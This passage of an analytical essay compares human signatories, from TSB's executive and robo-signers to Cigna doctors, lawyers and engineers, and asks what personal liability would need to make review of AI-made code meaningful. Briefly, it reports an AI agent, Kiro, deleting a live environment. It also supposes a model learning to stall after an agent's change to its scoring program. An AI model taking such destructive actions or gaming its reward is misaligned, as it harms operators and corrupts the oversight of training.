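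On 17 April Abarca attested to the board that SABIS was prepared for the move. His one paragraph on SABIS ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The next day the board received a 972-page memorandum. SABIS's letter was in an online evidence store but not in the board's papers.

The new platform went live on the weekend of 20 to 22 April, and customers immediately had trouble using online, mobile and telephone banking. The failures affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not resolve everything until December.

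The regulator did not expect Abarca to test the platform himself. To meet the reasonable-steps standard, he needed to do roughly the following:

- **Reassess the supplier after early problems.** TSB had already moved a few services, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had trouble with them. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the defects and that recovery had been too slow. He should have made sure that TSB formally reconsidered whether SABIS could deliver the rest.
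- **Find out how SABIS checked its subcontractors.** The board learned in October 2017 that TSB still did not understand the risks they posed. In February 2018 SABIS was still developing its procedures for managing them. Abarca should have established whether SABIS had tested the subcontractors' assurances or only collected them.
- **Replace predictions with facts.** SABIS's letter reported on tests it had already run, but part of it described only what SABIS and its subcontractors expected or intended. Abarca had more than a week after the last subcontractor replied to get an updated statement of what each company had completed.

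The regulator also criticised Abarca for not attaching the letter to his attestation or including it in the board's papers. Had directors seen it, they could have asked about the unfinished tests. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* stresses that the findings concerned his own assurance to the board, not a subordinate's mistake.

It is harder to say whether these steps would have prevented the failure. The technical causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the regulator found only that Abarca's failings "contributed" to the disruption. A second, equally optimistic letter would have changed nothing, but a precise question might have helped. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated the migration for TSB, found that SABIS had tested the platform's performance at only one of its two data centres. A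 list of completed tests for each site would have exposed that gap.

The regulator set Abarca's fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of £777,357, and cut it by 30% because he settled. Five years after the migration, he paid £81,620, about five and a half weeks' income. The regulator did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

Software teams could adopt most of what the regulator wanted from Abarca with little effort. A person approving an AI-made change can insist on seeing the test results instead of accepting an AI system's statement that the tests should pass, and can trust the system less after it has produced several faulty changes.

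### Robo-signing

In many US states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home. It usually supports its claim with an affidavit in which an employee swears that the borrower owes the stated amount. The employee must have personal knowledge of the facts, typically from examining the lender's records.

Jeffrey Stephan signed foreclosure affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, part of Ally Financial. In June 2010 he testified in a Maine case that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. He was supposed to read them for accuracy and legal justification, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* recounts that neither he nor his team verified the information, and that he signed without the legally required notary present.

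If Stephan worked 22 eight-hour days a month and did nothing but sign, he had 63 to 106 seconds for each document, which is enough time to check a name and a total but not to compare an affidavit with years of payment records.

Other lenders worked in a similar way. Beth Ann Cottrell, a manager at Chase, testified a month earlier that the managers in her group together signed about 18,000 documents a month. She said she did not have personal knowledge of their contents but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge."

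A QP could lawfully give a similar answer about most of a batch file. A witness signing an affidavit may not rely on colleagues in this way, because the judge relies on the witness having checked the facts. Cottrell at least claimed that her staff knew the facts, whereas neither Stephan nor his staff had verified them.

Ally halted evictions in 23 states and called the defect technical. That was partly fair, because many of the borrowers had stopped paying and a careful reader would have signed most of the same affidavits. But a homeowner with a wrong balance or a misplaced payment needed somebody to open the file. ProPublica later found that GMAC was still relying on documents that Stephan had signed.

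The lenders paid most of the cost. In February 2012 Ally, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which covered a range of mortgage abuses. Most of it was help for borrowers, such as reduced debts. People who had lost their homes and filed a claim received about $1,480 each. Lorraine Brown, who ran the document-processing company DocX, received the best-known prison sentence, five years. Her staff had forged signatures on more than a million mortgage documents, which is a different offence from signing one's own name to documents without reading them.

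Knowingly making a false statement under oath is a crime in the US, so the robo-signers could already be personally punished, and severely. They still signed thousands of times a month and testified about it openly. Presumably nobody they knew had ever been prosecuted for it, and their employers had built the job around that volume. Of the four cases, this one gives the strongest evidence that a heavy penalty does little when people do not expect it to apply to them.

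### Cigna's doctors

In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica on PxDx, a system Cigna used to process medical claims. An algorithm checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim did not match, the system prepared a denial and a company doctor signed it. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it as medically unnecessary.

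Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied around 60,000 claims a month. A former Cigna doctor said they could submit 50 denials at a time in ten seconds, without opening a patient's file.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. The second point is true, but the patient may still receive the bill. Faster payment is a reason to have software approve matching claims automatically, but it does not explain the doctor's role in the denials, since a doctor who spends a second on each one cannot be exercising medical judgement.

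A defender of the system could argue that the medical decision came earlier, when somebody at Cigna listed which diagnoses justified which tests. If doctors drew up that list carefully and checked samples of the results, reading every claim might add little. The company could then tell patients that software had denied the claim and offer an appeal to a doctor. A doctor's signature on each denial instead implies that a doctor has already considered the case, which may discourage patients from appealing.

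Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023, but did not sue the doctors who signed. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the reviews were unlawful.

### Which conditions were missing

| Signatory | Information | Competence | Time | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPs who certified valsartan | Test results that did not cover NDMA | Qualified, but few could judge the supplier's chemistry | Probably enough for the batch file | Strong in law |
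| Abarca at TSB | Incomplete, but he could have demanded more | Experienced in bank computing | More than a week after the last reply | He could have withheld his attestation |
| Stephan at GMAC | Loan records that he did not check | Probably enough to compare figures | 63 to 106 seconds at most | He could have declined to swear; the cost to him is unclear |
| Cigna's doctors | Patient files that they did not open | Medically qualified | 1.2 seconds on average | Formal, but under pressure to work fast |

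Personal liability had the best chance of helping at TSB. Abarca had the knowledge, authority and time to ask for better evidence, and lacked only a sufficient reason to doubt his former company. But he relied on the letter even though the reasonable-steps rule was already in force. Other executives may have learned more from the fine than from the rule, since no regulator had previously penalised a senior manager for this kind of failure.

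For Stephan and Cigna's doctors, the main obstacle to careful review was the workload their employers set. If GMAC had made Stephan spend ten minutes on each affidavit, he could have signed about 1,060 a month, and the company would have needed seven more signers to handle 8,000. A large enough fine might have made him resign, but his replacement would have faced the same workload. Making the employer liable addresses that problem more directly.

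The QPs had neither the tests nor the process knowledge to find NDMA. The best remedies would have come before the QP's signature, through a proper assessment when the supplier changed its process and a rule that somebody must identify unexplained peaks.

### Why the records show so few good reviews

These cases cannot show how common careless signing is, because they come from investigations of failures. When a reviewer catches a fault, the company corrects or discards the product, and nobody outside the company hears of it.

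Suppose that 100 careful signatories and 100 hasty ones each face one serious fault. Under the earlier model, a proper reading detects 75% of faults and a rushed one 15%, so the careful group lets 25 faults through and the hasty group 85. An investigator who studied all 110 failures would find that hasty signatories were responsible for 77% of them, although they made up half of the group. The investigator's records would not include the 90 faults that signatories stopped.

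The records also leave out cases where someone signed a document unread and no harm followed. Most of Stephan's affidavits may have been accurate, and he came to attention only because a homeowner's lawyer questioned him under oath. Reporters learned about PxDx from internal documents and former employees. The same habits may continue for years where no opponent has a reason to investigate.

Hindsight further distorts these case records. SABIS's letter looks plainly inadequate now, but nobody would have published it if the migration had succeeded. Abarca also settled, so no tribunal tested the regulator's account of what a reasonable executive would have done.

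### Signatories who refused

TSB originally planned to migrate in November 2017, and the Prudential Regulation Authority acknowledges that Abarca was "instrumental in the decision to postpone" when the platform was not ready. TSB announced the delay at the time, but the regulator described his part in it only because the later attempt failed. The decision shows that he was willing to delay a release when he could see the problem for himself.

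The engineer Allan McDonald refused to sign for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He was the senior representative at the launch site for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. The company's engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber seals, and Thiokol at first advised against launching. After NASA objected, Thiokol's managers reversed the advice, and a vice-president in Utah signed the new recommendation in McDonald's place. A seal failed the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

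McDonald had the information, the competence and the courage to refuse, but he could not stop the launch because his employer could get someone else to sign. Thiokol demoted him after he told investigators what had happened, then put him in charge of redesigning the rocket joints after members of Congress intervened. Requiring one named person's signature protects the public only if the company cannot replace that person overnight. The duty to report a QP's sudden replacement is a partial safeguard.

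In 2024 Rucker and Armstrong reported on Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who reviewed treatment requests prepared by the company's nurses. She said she found errors in the nurses' work and took the time to examine cases properly, while some colleagues simply accepted the recommended denial. Cigna tracked its doctors' speed and threatened to dismiss her for being too slow. The company said it did not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. Her reviews, unlike those under PxDx, concerned care that patients had not yet received, so a wrong denial could delay treatment.

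The best-documented successful refusal comes from a government reviewer. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, and the FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. By law, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly declared the application incomplete, despite persistent pressure from the company. She found the evidence of safety too weak, and later saw a report of nerve damage in patients abroad, but she did not yet know that thalidomide caused birth defects.

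The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in November 1961. By then the drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the US, where it was distributed only for trials. Historians can tell that Kelsey was right because other countries had approved it. If they had all refused it, her objections might now look like needless bureaucratic delay.

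## People who sign for AI-made work today

Case records cover only the few signatories whose failures somebody investigated. Lawyers provide a much larger sample, because judges around the world have written more than 2,000 decisions about court filings that contained material invented by AI.

In a US federal court, at least one lawyer must sign every filing made for a client. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A judge can fine the lawyer personally for a breach, and the authorities that license lawyers can suspend them. The opposing side also has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and a software release rarely has an opponent like that.

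### Lawyers and invented citations

In the usual failure, a lawyer asks a language model to draft an argument, the draft cites court decisions that do not exist, and the lawyer signs it without looking them up. In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six invented decisions. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

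Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

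In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number of new cases has since begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 in total, although late additions could raise that. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline is weak evidence about whether lawyers have become more careful.

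Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found monetary penalties in 158 of the lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000, and professional sanctions in 116. The largest monetary penalty was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that another judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts case and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) puts the total for all US courts in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000 or more.

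Even a direct warning does not always stop false citations. Scientific American reports that an Alabama lawyer who had cited a made-up precedent promised it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. The state's supreme court sanctioned him in April.

The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi once considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the result. It dropped the idea because it thought the existing rules would deter misconduct. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts this history in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a decision fining a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. No other lawyer had signed the brief. It was part of an appeal against penalties that a lower court had imposed on a colleague at the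 lawyer's firm for failing to investigate a claim before suing, so she almost certainly knew that courts punish lawyers for careless work.

### What the count can and cannot show

In each confirmed case involving a lawyer, a licensed professional who was personally liable for the filing signed it without an adequate check. Several hundred such cases show that liability does not always prevent nominal review. We can't tell how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly.

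If US lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in the period that produced the 361 cases, courts caught invented material in about one filing in 280. If lawyers filed ten million, the rate was about one in 28,000, and liability might be working very well. Either way, the true failure rate is higher than the detected one because, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out, we see only the lawyers who were caught and whose judges wrote about it.

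Researchers have started to estimate how many court filings people draft with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that in 2026 more than a third of the complaints examined in California's Santa Clara County showed signs of AI-assisted drafting. The figure excludes debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). It is also sensitive to the detection method. One AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, so the Stanford team had to calibrate its method against filings from Charlotin's database that were known to involve AI.

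*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone. Because the audit covered sound references as well as false ones, it could track how the rate of invented references changed as authors adopted language models. A similar audit of court filings would be more useful than a longer list of sanctioned lawyers.

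People who represent themselves offer a rough comparison, since they can also be fined but have no licence to lose. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) puts them at about 17% of plaintiffs in federal civil cases since generative AI became available, yet they account for 59% of the US cases in Charlotin's database. Very roughly, they appear there about seven times as often per plaintiff as people with lawyers. The database also covers state courts and defendants, so the true ratio could be quite different. Lawyers also have legal training and paid databases, so the gap doesn't show how much of their better record comes from liability.

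Many of the lawyers who explain why they did not check say they lacked time. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) cite several such cases in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They also asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify, so *τ* in the earlier model went up. Charlotin's figures suggest that the models and tools of 2026 have reversed part of this trend.

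Money and staff probably matter too. Stanford CIS (2025) examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that the great majority of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. These lawyers have fewer colleagues to check a draft, though large firms may also be better at catching errors before a judge sees them.

Some judges consider how much opportunity a signatory had to check the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach over one brief but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. Sparing him the fine seems fair, but if late delivery becomes a reliable excuse, signatories have less reason to insist on getting documents early.

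Several states now favour a narrower requirement than the general duty of reasonable inquiry. Florida changed its court rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Texas has proposed requiring signers to vouch that their citations, quotations and accounts of earlier rulings are not fabricated, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). A lawyer can check these things, and a judge can easily tell afterwards whether the lawyer did.

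### The engineer's seal

In the US, a licensed professional engineer must put a personal seal on the plans for a bridge, a water system or a large building. State boards issue the licences and can restrict or revoke them. Engineers may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge".

This is stricter than review. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines it as active engagement from conception to completion, with the engineer making the decisions or directing the people who make them. Looking over drawings after someone else has finished them does not count. North Carolina's version, as the state's transport department summarises it for its engineers (NCDOT, 2026), requires them to have authority to change, reject or approve the work throughout its development, and to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

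NSPE's ethics board applied the idea to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2). Engineer A, whose mentor had just retired, used AI for a report on a groundwater contaminant and for a set of design plans at the same site. Engineer A checked the report's key facts against journal articles, edited the text and sealed it. The plans were made with a drafting tool that was new to the market and that Engineer A had never used. After a cursory review and a few adjustments, they went to the client too. The client found that some dimensions did not line up and that the plans lacked safety features required by local regulations.

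The board accepted how Engineer A checked the report, but objected to the missing citations and to uploading the client's private data without permission. It judged the handling of the plans unethical because Engineer A had not kept responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the plans. The board held that AI-made technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and that the engineer should treat it like an intern's work, setting limits beforehand and challenging the result.

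An AI system also drafted the report, and most of Engineer A's effort went into checking it afterwards. Read literally, the definition requires more than checking a finished draft. The board still seems to have been satisfied, because Engineer A knew the subject, supplied the data, guided the draft with several prompts and then verified it. If that was the board's reasoning, a programmer who tells an AI agent what to build, sets its limits and tests what it produces could be in responsible charge of the code, but a colleague who first sees the change when asked to approve it could not.

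A software company that adopted this rule would therefore want the person who directed the AI to sign. That person knows why the change exists, which addresses the complaint that reviewers have nobody to ask. But the signer also wants the change to go live, so the company would need to require a second reviewer to keep the independence that banks demand of a validator.

Under *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), issued by North Carolina's licensing board, licence holders remain fully responsible for their work, however much of it AI did. They must keep detailed records, including input and output data, to demonstrate responsible charge. Such records help an investigator, but an engineer can keep a complete log of a design that he or she barely understood. Engineering has no equivalent of Charlotin's database, so there is not even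 a partial count of AI-made plans that engineers sealed with little review.

### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel's rule that a human must review AI-written code and sign off on it resembles responsible charge, but by adding the "Signed-off-by" line, a contributor certifies only that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The project adopted the line in 2004 during a dispute about who owned parts of Linux. Separate rules on AI assistants make the contributor responsible for reviewing AI-written code and answering for it. Under those rules, contributors should also name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line.

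The Linux kernel has another line, "Reviewed-by", for people who vouch for a change's quality. Those who add it state that they have carried out a technical review and know of no problem that should keep the change out. They expressly do not guarantee that it will work. A reviewer can sign this more honestly than a Qualified Person can sign their certificate, because it covers only what the reviewer did and knows.

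Contributors who break the rules can lose the maintainers' trust, but they face no fine. Losing that trust matters to people whose careers depend on getting code accepted. In 2021 the maintainers stopped taking contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there submitted deliberately flawed code to see whether reviewers would notice. The ban covered the whole university, including people who had nothing to do with the experiment.

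The maintainers also have a strong right to refuse changes. Nobody can order them to accept one by a deadline, and a change they ignore does not go in. Commercial programmers seldom have that freedom. The rule does not limit how many AI-written changes people may send, so it protects the kernel from unread code better than it protects the maintainers' time.

### Amazon's disputed rule

The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that an internal Amazon memo required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon denied introducing any such requirement and said that none of the incidents in question involved AI-written code.

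The two accounts contradict each other about the requirement, and outsiders cannot settle the matter. Amazon's point covers only code, but an AI agent can also break a service by acting on it directly, as Kiro did in December 2025 when it deleted a live environment.

If the memo was as the newspaper described it, the rule would have sent the work to competent reviewers senior enough to object, but it would also have created a queue. A senior engineer with eight junior colleagues who each make five AI-assisted changes a day would have forty to approve each day, or about 56 hours of reading at 1.39 hours per change. The company would have needed to slow the juniors down or free the seniors from much of their other work. Neither side has published any figures on whether reviews changed.

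### More code, and what happened to its quality

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise.

That is a better result than the model of reviewer effort would predict. If reviewers had spread the same hours over twice as many changes, each as likely to be faulty as before, they would have found 50% of the faults instead of 75%. The share they missed would have doubled, and reversals should have risen. Perhaps reviewers worked longer hours, or tools made checking faster, or AI-written changes had fewer faults to begin with.

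Reversals are an incomplete measure, though, because programmers often repair a faulty change with another change instead of reversing it, and a subtle security hole may go unnoticed for years. If a firm doubles its output and still reverses the same share of changes, its customers also experience twice as many failures, for example 40 in 2,000 changes instead of 20 in 1,000.

An earlier study by Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, covered more than 10,000 developers and was published in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more pull requests than light users, and each pull request spent 91% longer in review. Bugs per developer were 9% higher, a much smaller difference than in the number of changes. Some of these differences may come from the kind of team that adopts AI early.

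Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Review could be one of the bottlenecks, along with testing, planning and customers' limited demand for new versions.

These studies weaken the case for a signatory on every change. If quality holds up while output doubles, a firm can reasonably ask what a personally liable reviewer would add to its routine work. The case is stronger for changes whose failures are rare, expensive and slow to appear, such as changes to how an AI model learns. A count of reversed changes would miss most of these failures.

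### Who approves a model at an AI developer

The largest AI developers publish policies on when a model is safe enough to release, but most give the decision to a group or to "leadership". Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or someone he designates decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the decision to the company's governance bodies.

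Anthropic comes closest to naming a signatory. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made release decisions. The company announced that its co-founder Jared Kaplan would be the officer, so outsiders knew whom to ask. But the policy set no personal penalty for a bad decision. Kaplan could lose his position or reputation, as any executive could, but no regulator licenses scaling officers or can ban one from the industry.

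None of these policies requires a named person to approve individual changes to training code. Suppose an AI agent speeds up the program that scores a model's practice answers, but mistakenly makes it give full marks to any answer that runs out of time. The program passes every speed test. Over the following weeks, the model learns to stall on hard questions. The executive who approves its release sees a finished model and a report on its behaviour, much as a QP saw tablets and a laboratory report that did not cover NDMA. Someone who understood the scoring program would have been far more likely to catch the error when the agent made the change.

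Laws on AI developers also put most of the duties on companies. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe how they govern them. Companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. Companies that sign it agree to make suitable senior managers, such as the head of research, responsible for managing the most serious risks. This is similar to the UK's senior-manager regime, except that the code doesn't include a fine.

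The newest US commitments follow the same pattern and don't require any individual to sign for a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, the White House said on 3 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January. The commitments come from an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it mainly risks embarrassment. An auditor could ask how a company reviews changes to training code and test a sample of those changes.

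### Competent people under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight of it to individuals with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the system's maker to design it so that these people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

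This covers the information, competence and power to refuse that substantive review needs, but it covers time only if "support" includes it. However, the overseer does not sign anything, and the Act's fines for breaching these duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, are aimed at the organisation that makes or uses the system. Normally, only an employer could discipline the overseer.

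The Act would apply to the bank's credit model in the earlier example, but generally not to the AI agent that rewrote it, because using a coding tool on a high-risk system does not by itself make the tool high-risk. The person who oversees the model's lending decisions may never see the code change. The maker may have to assess the system again after a large enough change, but this too depends on someone recognising that the change is large.

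The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Nobody will know for some time whether assigning competent people leads to better oversight. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which cover the large developers, have applied since August 2025.

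### What a signatory would need

Lawyers are liable for the AI-made work they sign but don't have much help in meeting that liability. Overseers under the AI Act will have such help but won't be liable. A person asked to sign for AI-made changes would need at least four things before we could expect a penalty to improve the review. The QP and bank rules supply some of them, although they were written for other work. The US guidance on bank models excludes generative AI, and the EU's draft Annex 22 would keep it out of critical uses.

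| What the signatory needs | QP rules | Bank rules |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on volume | No. The 2026 reform ties resources to workload only for decentralised manufacture | No cap, though a UK senior manager may answer for resources |
| Independent tests | Partly. Laboratory tests and audits, often by the company itself or its supplier | Yes for material changes, through independent validation |
| A right to hold the release | Yes. Nothing goes on sale without the certificate | Partly. A change classed as minor may never reach a validator |
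| A certificate limited to what can be checked | No. The QP certifies full compliance | No certificate, but the reasonable-steps test limits what a UK senior manager answers for |

A cap on a reviewer's work has to be based on how much they read, not how many changes they sign. If a company allows each reviewer five changes a day, programmers will bundle their work into five very large ones. A study of code review at Cisco, published in 2006 by the toolmaker SmartBear, recommended reading no more than about 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. At that speed, a 2,000-line change takes at least four hours, spread over several sittings. A company could set its own limit by planting faults in changes and finding the speed at which its reviewers begin to miss them. Any such limit would have prevented Cigna's doctors from denying claims in 1.2 seconds each.

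The tests a signatory relies on must be independent of whatever wrote the change, because an AI system that misunderstands a requirement may write faulty code and then a test with the same mistake. Someone else, or at least a different system working from the original requirement, should write the tests.

AI can help here if it leaves the reviewer something to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided without hearing from the debtor. Of these, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented any judgment. An AI assistant that pointed to the relevant passages in the documents cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. The gains were largest where the law required a long search through the file.

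The best automated checker that Liu and colleagues tested on legal citations found 84.4% of the planted errors, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. Half of the test excerpts, which came from real briefs, contained a planted error. In ordinary filings with far fewer errors, an even larger share of the warnings would be false, and a busy lawyer might soon dismiss them.

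Software can easily give a reviewer the right to hold a release, because most code-hosting sites can block a change until a particular person approves it. Deciding how a refusal can be overridden is harder. A manager who thinks an urgent security fix cannot wait should be able to override the reviewer, but only by signing in their own name, so that liability moves to the person who made the decision. The manager should not be able to quietly ask a more obliging colleague to sign instead, as Morton Thiokol did before the Challenger launch. A company that removes a reviewer soon after a refusal could be required to explain why to its auditor, much as a manufacturer must tell the authorities about an unexpected change of Qualified Person.

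The certificate could then be short. For example, a reviewer might sign that they have read all 340 changed lines, can explain what the change is for, have seen a named set of independent tests pass on this exact version, and know of no unresolved fault. An investigator could check most of this, partly by asking the reviewer to explain the code. The reviewer would not certify that the change is safe, because nobody can know that from reading the code.

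A narrow certificate has a drawback, because people tend to check what they sign for and neglect the rest. Florida's lawyers must now verify that a case exists and that they have cited it accurately, but a real, accurately cited case can still be irrelevant to the argument. A reviewer could likewise sign every line of the short certificate truthfully and still miss the fault that turned away seasonal workers in the earlier credit model. The company would have to remain responsible for harms of that kind, since it can pay for monitoring after release and decides how much risk to take.
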